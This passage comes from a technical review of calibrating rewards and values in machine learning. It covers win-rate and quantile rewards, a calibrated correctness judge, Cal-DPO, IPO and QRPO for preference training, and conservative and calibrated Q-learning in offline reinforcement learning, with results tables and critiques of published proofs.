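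### Win rates and quantiles against a reference model

Another approach replaces the reward with an answer's chance of beating the output of a reference model. Lee and colleagues use it to train models that generate images from text. For each prompt, the original model produces N images, and a reward model scores them. The calibrated reward of image i is its average probability of beating the others:

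R(i) = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ σ(r_i − r_j), over all other images j

The prompt's constant cancels in every difference, so the method needs no human ratings, but it requires several samples from the reference model for every prompt. Lee and colleagues used 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts.

A version with a hard cutoff uses the quantile, the share of the reference model's answers that have a lower reward. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) do this for language models in *InfAlign*, then transform the quantile to suit how developers will select answers, such as taking the best of several. The table shows both measures for four outputs from one prompt. Ties count as half in the quantiles.

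| Rewards | Win rates | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 0 | 0.80, 0.55, 0.55, 0.10 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All raised by 5 | 0.80, 0.55, 0.55, 0.10 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All doubled | 0.92, 0.53, 0.53, 0.01 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Converting a reward model's scores to win rates removes the additive constant. Converting them to quantiles also removes the multiplier, but it discards the size of the differences, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one.

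Both scales are relative to the reference model. Its own outputs have an average win rate of exactly 0.5 for every prompt, because the two probabilities in each pair add up to one. A win rate of 0.80 could belong to the best of four excellent images or the best of four terrible ones, so the scale cannot show which prompts the reference model handles badly. The same image would also get a lower score if the reference model were better.

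The main benefit of win rates is that they put different rewards on a common range. Lee and colleagues average the win rates from three reward models, which measure overall human preference, the match between image and prompt, and beauty. They then train the image model so that the gap between its implicit rewards for two images, multiplied by β, equals the gap between their average win rates. Constants that depend only on the prompt would cancel in this gap even with raw scores, but win rates also prevent any reward model from contributing a gap larger than one.

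The table shows the results of training on the beauty score alone. Each figure is the share of prompts on which the trained model beat the original model, Stable Diffusion XL, according to one of the three reward models. The comparison methods are direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the next section explains, and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the same target gap for every pair.

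| Method | Overall preference | Match with prompt | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.6% | 46.4% | 81.8% |
| IPO | 53.3% | 48.5% | 76.1% |
| Win rates | 54.1% | 49.6% | 83.1% |

Training on win rates gave the best result in every column and weakened the match between image and prompt less than DPO did. With all three rewards, the method also raised the overall score on GenEval, a benchmark for following prompts, from 0.55 to 0.59. None of these tests compares training on win rates with training on raw reward gaps, so they don't isolate the effect of calibration. Changing how the loss weights different amounts of image noise also helped, raising the share of wins for beauty in the three-reward experiment from 70.8% to 79.2%.

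### The probability that an answer is correct

Where answers are right or wrong, the probability of correctness is a scale that means the same for every prompt. Agnihotri and Kapoor built a reward from a 26-billion-parameter judge that reads a problem and an answer and gives the probability that the answer is correct. They ask the question with its two options in both orders and average the results, since language models often favour one position. Platt scaling then gives the reward:

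reward = σ(1.036 × log-odds of the judge's probability − 0.556)

A judge's probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. The two constants were fitted on 1,024 labelled answers that four other language models gave to mathematics problems. About a hundred labels, the number given in the abstract, were enough in the tests on fixed datasets, but the training experiments used the fit on 1,024.

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with GRPO for 100 steps. The runs differed only in their reward. In one control, the reward came from the judge's underlying 27-billion-parameter language model, using its ordinary output probabilities with the same averaging and the same labels for Platt scaling. They measured accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH500 and ECE on the 25,600 answers the small model wrote during each run.

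| Reward | Accuracy after training | ECE during training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Ordinary output probabilities | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The calibrated judge nearly matched the answer key without seeing the correct answers. Its 1.3-point lead over the ordinary output probabilities is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). Better calibration can help only to a limited extent here, because GRPO removes any constant shared by a prompt's scores. In addition, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong in 57% of the groups, so there was little to learn from their order.

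The calibration held up well as the small model changed. Although Agnihotri and Kapoor never refitted the Platt constants, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout the run. It would have risen above the true accuracy if the small model had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

Calibration was worse on harder problems. In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used only the 1,758 problems that the small model solved at most three times in eight attempts. The average predicted probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, and the ECE was 0.11. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1%, versus 75.3% with the answer key. That difference was not significant either.

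A change in the share of correct answers could explain much of this error. In the data used for the Platt fit, 36% of the answers were correct, compared with 17% on the hard problems. If the judge's evidence about each answer is equally strong on the hard problems, the intercept should be about 1.0 lower there, and a reward of 0.50 should be about 0.27. The same reasoning implies that a fixed map will give rewards that are too low as a language model improves. The 100-step run is a weak test of this because accuracy rose by only a few points.

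The constants can also need refitting for other subjects. Those fitted to mathematics gave an ECE of 0.142 on programming answers, and refitting on 100 labelled programming answers reduced it to 0.090. The training results come from one small language model, one subject and one run per reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which makes the judge.

### Are ratings too noisy to serve as anchors?

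Developers prefer comparisons partly because people use rating scales inconsistently, so anchoring rewards to ratings may seem to bring that inconsistency back. Ratings were indeed less consistent in the painting study. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement between the experts' rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 groups. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but the advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of both.

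Those figures concern the order of the paintings, which an anchored model can still learn from comparisons. The anchor only has to set the level of the scores, and random errors in ratings largely average out. If single ratings vary by about one point, the average of 25 independent ratings has a typical error of 0.2 points. Comparisons within a prompt can't determine the level, however many there are. A few anchors can also serve many items if the model carries the level over to prompts without ratings. Agnihotri and Kapoor needed to fit only two constants for all their mathematics problems, though the hard problems show the limits of sharing them.

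Systematic errors are more serious, because they do not average out. If raters are more generous towards one type of prompt, every answer to such prompts is scored too high, however many ratings the developer collects. Chen and colleagues suspect a related fault in their own labels for general topics, which a language model produced with simple manual corrections. Adding these labels lowered accuracy on some benchmarks. For role-playing conversations, they used more careful human labels. Adding these raised the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring answer was actually good from 49.4% to 50.7%, and from 54.1% to 55.8% when the training data also included general comparisons without quality labels.

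## Calibrating the implicit reward in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a language model on human comparisons without first training a separate reward model. It computes the reward from the language model's own probabilities. The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, as with an ordinary reward model, but in DPO the value of a single reward also shows whether training has made an answer more or less likely.

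### From a reward to a ratio of probabilities

DPO starts from the solution of KL-regularised training in the previous section, p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives a compact version of the derivation:

1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln [p*(y) / p_ref(y)] + β ln Z.
2. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so β ln Z cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards.
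3. The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. DPO therefore puts the model in training, p, in place of p* and fits it to the recorded choices.

Let h(y) = ln [p(y) / p_ref(y)] be the implicit reward, with h_w for the chosen answer and h_l for the rejected one. The loss is

−ln σ(β(h_w − h_l))

An implicit reward of 0 means an answer is as likely as it was before training, and 0.693 means it is twice as likely. These values leave out the factor β, which many papers include in the implicit reward.

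### A lower loss with a less likely answer

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 0.20 each. The table shows two possible results of training with β = 1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | h_w | h_l | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | −0.69 | −3.00 | 0.095 |
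| Chosen rises | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.69 | −1.61 | 0.095 |

The chosen answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one in both cases, so the loss is the same. In the first case, the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

Adding a constant to all of an ordinary reward model's rewards for a prompt doesn't change the preferences it predicts. The implicit reward is more constrained because it is computed from a language model's probabilities, which must sum to one. This would fix the level of the implicit reward if the comparisons covered every possible answer. But real datasets often contain only two answers per prompt, so the rewards of both can shift by the same amount while the probabilities of the other answers change to keep the total at one.

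*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in the preferred answers' likelihood "likelihood displacement". It can be harmless when the probability moves to answers that are just as good, but the damage can also be severe, even after training on a single prompt with one-token answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as training data.

According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO training step makes an answer more likely if its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance that the current model implies. At the start, the implied chance is 0.5 for every answer, so most preferred answers should become more likely. They often become less likely instead, probably because all answers share the network's weights. An update that makes the rejected answer less likely also affects similar answers,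 including the chosen one. *DPO-Shift* also identifies the similarity of the two answers as an important factor.

### Cal-DPO's targets

Xiao and colleagues try to stop the fall with calibrated direct preference optimisation (Cal-DPO). Their definition of scale calibration requires h(y) = r(y) / β for every answer in the data. Comparisons do not provide the true reward r, so they assign +1/2 to every chosen answer and −1/2 to every rejected one. The loss is

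−ln σ(h_w − h_l) + (h_w − 1/(2β))² + (h_l + 1/(2β))²

The first term is DPO's loss without the factor β. The squared terms pull the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, which are 5 and −5 when β = 0.1. The chosen answer should then become about 148 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about 1/148 as likely.

The squared terms can also be written as

½(h_w − h_l − 1/β)² + ½(h_w + h_l)²

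The first part sets the gap between the two implicit rewards, as an earlier method already did. Only the second part depends on their level. It pulls their midpoint towards zero, much as the reference item in calibrated softmax fixes the level of a ranker's scores.

### IPO fixes only the gap

That method is identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose loss is

(h_w − h_l − 1/(2β))²

It addresses a different weakness of DPO. If people always prefer the same answer, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, however large β is, so the penalty for leaving the reference model loses its force. IPO's loss starts to rise once the gap passes its target. If the same pair appears many times with varying choices, the best gap depends on the share of people who prefer the first answer. With β = 0.1, the best gaps are:

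| Share who prefer the first answer | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| 100% | no finite gap | 5 |

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. But IPO does not prevent displacement. When β = 0.1, implicit rewards of 2.5 and −2.5 give zero loss, and so do −10 and −15. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also objects that IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from the reference model's.

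### Results for Cal-DPO

In their main experiment, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. The chosen answer is the one with the highest average score, and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three. The table shows results on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), following explicit instructions (IFEval) and school science questions (ARC).

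| Method | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.13 | 2.04 | 3.21 | 58.28 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 1.36 | 10.49 | 61.26 |
| IPO | 27.14 | 1.25 | 11.52 | 60.84 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 1.38 | 12.45 | 55.38 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 2.15 | 13.32 | 57.00 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.87 | 2.42 | 21.72 | 63.23 |

Cal-DPO scored highest in every column, and DPO made the model worse at mathematics. Cal-DPO also led on three other benchmarks, but by less than one point. On MATH, it improved on CPO by 12.5% in relative terms, but by only 0.27 points.

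The GSM8K results do not show that fixing the level is necessary. SLiC's hinge loss, like DPO's loss, depends only on the gap, yet SLiC came within 1.13 points of Cal-DPO. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so sampling error alone is about 1.3 points per score. Cal-DPO's advantage on IFEval is much larger and harder to attribute to chance, although Xiao and colleagues give no error bars.

They also trained Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4 compared the trained model's outputs with those from before preference training and with the answers people had chosen. CPO and DPO+NLL both add a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen answer.

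| Method | Summaries: wins against earlier model | Summaries: wins against chosen answer | Dialogue: wins against earlier model | Dialogue: wins against chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.22% | 57.58% | 69.32% | 59.35% |
| DPO+NLL | 69.37% | 55.26% | 65.34% | 55.28% |
| CPO | 73.13% | 58.89% | 72.30% | 63.39% |
| Cal-DPO | 75.61% | 59.37% | 73.52% | 64.61% |

Cal-DPO's win rate was 1.8 to 5.3 points higher than DPO's across all four comparisons, but at most 2.5 points higher than CPO's. DPO+NLL did worse than DPO, so training the model to raise the chosen answer's likelihood does not reliably help.

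On UltraFeedback and the summaries, the chosen answers' implicit rewards fell below zero with DPO but, as intended, kept rising and stayed positive with Cal-DPO. The rejected answers' rewards fell with both methods, and the gap between chosen and rejected rewards grew.

Cal-DPO's loss pulls the implicit rewards of chosen answers towards a positive target whatever the true reward is, so positive values are not evidence that the two match. In another experiment, the model completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the match could have been tested directly. Xiao and colleagues report that the average reward was 0.645 with Cal-DPO and 0.617 with DPO, but they do not report how closely the implicit rewards matched the classifier's.

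### The missing normalising term

The definition of scale calibration has a problem of its own. The following objection is an original calculation, not one from a published critique. According to the first step of the derivation, the exact optimum satisfies

h(y) = r(y) / β − ln Z

Xiao and colleagues' definition leaves out ln Z. This omission doesn't affect the difference between two rewards, but it matters when each reward has its own target. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with true rewards of +1/2 and −1/2. With β = 0.1, Z = ½e⁵ + ½e⁻⁵ ≈ 74.2 and ln Z ≈ 4.307.

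| | Better answer | Worse answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-DPO's targets | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| Exact optimum | 0.693 | −9.307 | 10 |
| Lowest Cal-DPO loss | 0.69 | −5.02 | 5.71 |

An implicit reward of 5 would require a probability of 0.5 × 148, or about 74. The highest possible implicit reward is 0.693, which corresponds to a probability of 1. Because the target of 5 is unattainable, minimizing the loss produces a compromise in which the gap between the rewards is too small. The worse answer keeps a probability of 0.33%, compared with 0.005% at the optimum. DPO would learn the correct gap of 10 from unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

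The definition can still hold, because the true reward is determined only up to a constant for each prompt. Subtracting β ln Z from both rewards gives 0.069 and −0.931, and the optimum then satisfies the definition exactly. But this constant varies from prompt to prompt, while Cal-DPO uses +1/2 and −1/2 for every prompt.

The compromise contradicts Xiao and colleagues' claim that Cal-DPO, DPO and reinforcement learning converge to the same optimum with enough data. They base this claim on their Theorem 2, in which a version of the Cal-DPO loss with known rewards is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the trained model and the optimum. The theorem fails in a simple case where the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. Both answers have a reward of 0, so the reference model is optimal. A model that gives each answer 0.5 has a divergence of 2.76, but its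 Cal-DPO loss is only 1.20. The proof bounds the divergence with a sum of squared errors over all answers, then wrongly replaces the sum with an average under the reference model, which gives the rare answer almost no weight.

### Why training can still approach the targets

With real text, the limit on the chosen answer is much looser. The reference model may give a long answer a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. Making that answer e⁵ (about 148) times as likely takes negligible probability from other answers, so a target of 5 is attainable. Since the data contain few of the possible answers to each prompt, the model can approach the targets for all the answers in the data while the probabilities of unseen answers change to keep the total at 1.

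Those implicit rewards may not apply to new answers. The average implicit reward over the reference model's own answers cannot be positive, and it is zero only if training has not changed the model. If both answers in each pair are typical outputs of the reference model, the midpoint of their rewards should be below zero, but Cal-DPO sets it at zero. UltraFeedback's answers come from many models, so the mismatch may be smaller there.

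Some targets are out of reach even for long answers. Xiao and colleagues searched values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 and report using 0.001, which puts the targets at 500 and −500. If an answer has 200 tokens and the reference model gives each a log probability of −1 on average, its implicit reward cannot exceed 200, even if the trained model becomes certain of the answer. Such targets determine which way the implicit rewards move more than how far. At the start of training, the squared terms push the gap wider with a slope of 1,000, while the pull on the midpoint is zero. That pull reaches a slope of 100 only when the two implicit rewards sum to 100 or −100.

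The labels +1/2 and −1/2 are also a convention, not a measured reward. An answer gets +1/2 for beating the one it is paired with, whether it is brilliant or mediocre, and can get −1/2 when paired with a stronger one. Its average label over many comparisons is its win rate minus one half, which depends on the answers it is compared with. UltraFeedback also has GPT-4's score for each answer, which the loss could have used as a reward, but the pairs keep only which answer won.

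### Computing the normalising term exactly

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, keep ln Z in the target. Their method, QRPO, minimises

(r(y) − β ln Z − βh(y))²

This needs no pairs, because each answer has its own target. But Z is hard to estimate because it is the average of exp(r / β) over the reference model's answers, and a few rare answers with very high rewards can dominate it. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples when rewards are normally distributed and β = 0.1.

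QRPO avoids this by replacing each reward with its quantile among the reference model's answers. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt. The average can then be calculated exactly:

Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

The table compares the resulting targets for the implicit reward with Cal-DPO's. In both methods, the assigned rewards span a range of one.

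| β | Cal-DPO: chosen and rejected | QRPO: best, median and worst answer | Share of reference answers that should become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 and −5 | 2.3, −2.7 and −7.7 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 50 and −50 | 4.6, −45.4 and −95.4 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 500 and −500 | 6.9, −493 and −993 | 1% |

When β is small, an optimal model makes almost all of the reference model's typical answers less likely, including many that won a comparison, so a drop in a chosen answer's likelihood is not necessarily a fault. In one dataset, the chosen answers had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. QRPO made the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely when β was 0.1, but it made both less likely when β was 0.01 or lower, as the exact targets imply.

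Matrenok and colleagues still consider the fall risky, because nothing controls where the lost probability goes. They got their best chat results with β = 0.0003, but with small β, models that improved quickly at first later got sharply worse.

They trained 225 models with each method. On programming problems, QRPO's answers passed 32.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% before this training. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, a Llama model trained on UltraFeedback reached a length-adjusted win rate of 49.8% with QRPO and 39.4% with DPO. A Mistral model reached 38.8% with both. They did not compare QRPO with Cal-DPO.

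QRPO also requires a reward model and sample answers from the reference model. Its scale is relative to the reference model, like the win rates in the previous section. The quantiles become less informative once the trained model is much better than the reference model, though updating the reference model between rounds of training can help.

### Later tests

Later work often describes Cal-DPO without testing it. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) claims stable training without Cal-DPO's extra terms, but its experiments compare the new method only with DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Cal-DPO among simple remedies for displacement but says the practical effect of displacement is not well known.

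In an independent comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 variants of DPO, using five runs for each. On GSM8K, Cal-DPO scored 52.16% and DPO 49.76%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.093), and none of the variants significantly beat plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so five runs could easily miss a real gain of two or three points.

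Li did not reproduce the 13-point gain that Xiao and colleagues found for Cal-DPO on GSM8K, but plain DPO left less for Cal-DPO to correct in Li's test. Li used preference pairs from GSM8K's own training problems, and plain DPO raised accuracy by about 18 points instead of lowering it. Li's results may also not carry over to larger models. Among the main methods Li compared, SimPO ranked second to last at 1.5 billion parameters, ahead of only one variant of reinforcement learning, but first at 7 billion.

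*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) tests a related assumption, that a model keeps its abilities if the chosen answers stay likely. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about financial filings, using DPO on average log probabilities per token plus a term that supports the chosen answers. The implicit reward of the chosen answers stayed almost flat, and more than 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected rewards came from the rejected answers. Over eight runs, accuracy at extracting details from filings hardly changed (−0.55 points), and accuracy at writing structured tool calls fell by 3.52 points. But accuracy at sorting queries into five categories, a task absent from the preference data, fell by 30 points. The supporting term did not prevent this loss, and because Yuan did not train a model without the term, the experiment does not show whether it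 reduced the loss.

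## Calibrated Q-learning in offline reinforcement learning

Cal-DPO has to set its own reward targets because preference comparisons don't record how much better one response is than another. In offline reinforcement learning, the recorded rewards provide the scale, but a common correction for actions missing from the dataset can push Q-values far below the returns the policy would receive.

### Why untried actions look too good

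Q-learning trains Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′ in the next state s′

where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor. The maximum covers every action, including those that never occur in the data for that state. Nothing in the data corrects the estimates for these actions, and the maximum picks whichever estimate is highest. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 0.5, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The errors average out to zero, but the highest of the ten estimates is about 0.96 on average. This value enters the target for the previous state, so the error spreads backwards to other estimates, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

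An online learner would soon try the overrated action, receive about 0.5 and correct its estimate. An offline learner cannot do this, so the errors build up as training continues. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows this on a simulated running task, where the policy's return first rises and then falls sharply. Larger datasets generally did not prevent the fall, which distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting. The tutorial calls this decline "unlearning", but this report follows later papers in using the word for a drop at the start of online fine-tuning.

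### How conservative Q-learning lowers the values

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. Their method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), minimises

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

The penalty lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. The constant α sets the penalty's weight. In this version, the target uses the value of the policy's next action instead of the maximum value over actions.

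If every value could move independently, as in a table, the loss would be lowest at

Q(s, a) = target − α × (π(a) / π_β(a) − 1)

where π(a) is the probability that the learned policy takes the action and π_β(a) is the action's share of the data for that state. Suppose the data contain one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, while the policy takes each half the time. The common action's value rises by 0.44α and the rare action's value falls by 4α, so the policy's average value falls by 1.78α. This average falls whenever the policy differs from the data.

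Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's learned value is very unlikely to exceed its true value. The proofs cover tables, linear models and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. They also don't limit how far the learned value can fall. Small reductions add up because each target includes the lowered value of the next state. With α = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a reduction of 0.178 in every state adds up to 17.8, even if the highest possible return is 1.

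A common version of CQL replaces the first average in the penalty with ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over all actions. The penalty is then the softmax loss from learning to rank, with actions in place of documents and the recorded action in place of the clicked document. Adding the same constant to every action's value in a state changes neither version of the penalty, so the squared error determines the level of the values. The targets in that error already include the reductions in later states.

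Kumar and colleagues compared estimated values with the policy's true discounted return on three datasets for a simulated one-legged robot. CQL's values were between 7.5 and 43.2 too low. Another common safeguard, taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble of 2 to 20 networks, produced values that were about 2,500 to 26 trillion too high.

CQL still found good policies. On four difficult mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, it scored between 14.9 and 61.2 out of 100, while no earlier method scored above 8. In *CORL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) got somewhat higher scores on the same mazes with their own implementation, but found CQL extremely sensitive to its settings. On tasks with a robotic hand, their version averaged 1.5, compared with 48.2 for imitating the recorded actions.

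### How low values cause unlearning

A learned value that is too low makes worse actions look better. Suppose the policy is worth 0.7 but its learned value is −10. When the learner tries a new action that is truly worth 0.1, the policy switches to it. If the learner also keeps trying the old action, that action's learned value eventually rises to 0.7 and the policy can switch back, but the learner has used part of its interaction to recover the policy it started with.

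The table compares three new actions with the current policy at different learned values, assuming the learner estimates the new actions correctly.

| Learned value of the current policy | New action worth 0.1 | New action worth 0.6 | New action worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | looks better | looks better | looks better |
| 0 | looks better | looks better | looks better |
| 0.5 | looks worse | looks better | looks better |
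| 0.7 (correct) | looks worse | looks worse | looks better |

Only the action worth 0.8 is a real improvement. A floor of 0.5 under the learned value keeps the policy from switching to the action worth 0.1, but it may still switch to the one worth 0.6. A floor of 0 would prevent neither switch, even though it would remove most of the error in the value of −10.

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) studied unlearning on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up an object and puts it in a container. Four offline methods, including CQL, reached a normalised score of about 0.5 before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, CQL's success rate dropped at first, while its average Q-value jumped from far below the true returns towards their actual range. The success rate recovered while the values were adjusting. The other three methods improved only slowly.

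This timing fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the data also change when fine-tuning begins. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) gave an earlier, broader explanation: the policy reaches states and actions outside the original data, where its Q-values can be very inaccurate, and training on them destroys the good initial policy. A floor can correct only Q-values that are too low.

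### A floor under the policy's value

Nakamoto and colleagues call a Q-function calibrated if, for every state s in the data,

average of Q(s, a) over the learned policy's actions ≥ V^μ(s)

Here μ is a reference policy, and V^μ(s) is the true expected return from starting in state s and following μ. Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) uses the behaviour policy as its reference because the data contain returns from that policy.

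The definition is one-sided. A Q-function that gives every action a value of one million would satisfy it. The upper limit comes from CQL's penalty, which should keep the learned value at or below the learned policy's true value. When both conditions hold,

true value of the reference policy ≤ learned value ≤ true value of the learned policy

In the example, the learned value can then lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the error can vary between states. Two states where the policy is worth 0.7 could have learned values of 0.5 and 0.7, while a state where it is worth 0.65 has a learned value of 0.6. No increasing function could convert these learned values into the true ones, so they would fail Yan and colleagues' definition for rankers, which requires a single conversion to make all the learned values equal the true ones.

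In one respect, however, Nakamoto and colleagues' condition is stricter: it allows no conversion, because Q-values enter the training targets alongside real rewards.

Both limits can hold only if the learned policy is at least as good as the reference policy. If an expert policy with a value of 0.9 collected the data and the learned policy has a value of 0.7, no estimate can be both at least 0.9 and at most 0.7. The lower limit would then cause overestimation.

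### The one-line change

Cal-QL keeps CQL's loss but replaces Q(s, a) in the first part of the penalty with a maximum:

α × (average of max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s)) over the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

Suppose the reference value is 0.5. If an action's learned value is 0.8, the maximum of the two is 0.8, and the penalty pushes the learned value down as in CQL. If the learned value is 0.4, the maximum is 0.5 and small changes in the learned value don't affect it, so the downward push disappears. The second part of the penalty still pushes the values of recorded actions up.

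The penalty is no longer translation-invariant below the floor. If all of a state's values are below the reference value, raising them equally leaves the first part at the reference value and reduces the total penalty. The reference value acts as an anchor, much like the item with a fixed score in calibrated softmax. But it isn't a hard limit, because the squared error can still pull a value below it, and changing the network for one state also affects others. Nakamoto and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the condition for every state and action, but that it held on average in their experiments.

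Cal-QL usually computes the reference value for each state from the recorded episodes, by adding up the discounted rewards from that state to the end of the episode. This sum is called the return-to-go. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 69 steps later gives a return-to-go of about 0.50. The calculation uses no learned values, so errors in the estimated values of untried actions cannot affect it.

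However, a single episode gives only one sample of the behaviour policy's return. Suppose half the episodes from a state end with a return of 1 and the other half with 0, so the true reference value is 0.5. If the learned value is 0.4, a floor of 0.5 would remove the downward push completely, but the sampled floors remove it only for the episodes with a return of 1. If the learned value is 0.8, a floor of 0.5 would leave the push in place, but the sampled floors still remove it for those episodes.

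During fine-tuning, Cal-QL keeps the same form of loss and trains on a mixture of offline and newly collected data. In the main experiments, the offline dataset supplied a quarter or half of each batch.

### Miscalibration and overestimation

Nakamoto and colleagues analyse fine-tuning in terms of regret, the return lost by not following the best possible policy from the start. Let V* be the best policy's value in the starting state, V^π the current policy's true value, and Q_max the highest learned value of any action there. The regret in one round of interaction has two parts:

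V* − V^π = (V* − Q_max) + (Q_max − V^π)

They call the first part miscalibration and the second overestimation. The table shows both for a best policy worth 0.9 and a current policy worth 0.7.

| Q_max | Miscalibration | Overestimation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.9 | −10.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | −4.1 | 4.3 | 0.2 |

The learned value cancels out of the sum, but the split allows each part to be limited separately. A floor of 0.5 limits miscalibration to 0.4, and conservative values keep overestimation at or below zero. The regret is then at most 0.4, so the current policy is worth at least 0.5, the value of the reference policy. This rules out a collapse to 0.1 but still allows a fall from 0.7 to 0.5.

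An informal theorem extends the argument to K rounds of fine-tuning. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it says that total regret is no more than the smaller of these two expressions:

C × H × √(d × K × ln |F|)

K × (V* − V^μ) + H × √(d_μ × K × ln |F|)

H is the number of steps in an episode, and |F| is the number of candidate Q-functions. The learning problem has complexity d for the full set of candidates and d_μ ≤ d for the subset calibrated with respect to the reference policy. C is large if the data poorly cover what the best policy would do.

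The first expression grows with the square root of K, so the average regret per round tends to zero. The second includes a fixed amount of regret per round, but it can be smaller than the first if the reference policy is nearly optimal or fine-tuning is short. For example, if the two were 10√K and 0.4K + 2√K, they would be 100 and 60 after 100 rounds but 1,000 and 4,200 after 10,000 rounds.

The theorem concerns an idealised algorithm that raises every value below the reference value to the reference value. It assumes that all candidate Q-functions are conservative. The last step of the published proof has a gap. The proof derives the first expression when the floor is rarely active and the second otherwise, but this does not establish that the smaller of the two always applies, because the expression derived for a given case could be the larger one. The split into two parts is still valid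 because it is simple algebra.

### Results on eleven tasks

Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL on four maze tasks, three kitchen tasks for a robot arm, three tasks for a robotic hand, and the pick-and-place task. Fine-tuning lasted between 100,000 and 1.25 million steps. The table shows success rates before and after fine-tuning, except for the kitchen tasks, where it shows the share of four subtasks completed. Regret is an average over fine-tuning, with 0 for a perfect score throughout and 1 for no success. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is the offline method that UNIQ builds on.

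| Task | CQL score | IQL score | Cal-QL score | CQL regret | IQL regret | Cal-QL regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, diverse | 25 → 87 | 40 → 59 | 33 → 95 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Large maze, play | 34 → 76 | 41 → 51 | 26 → 90 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
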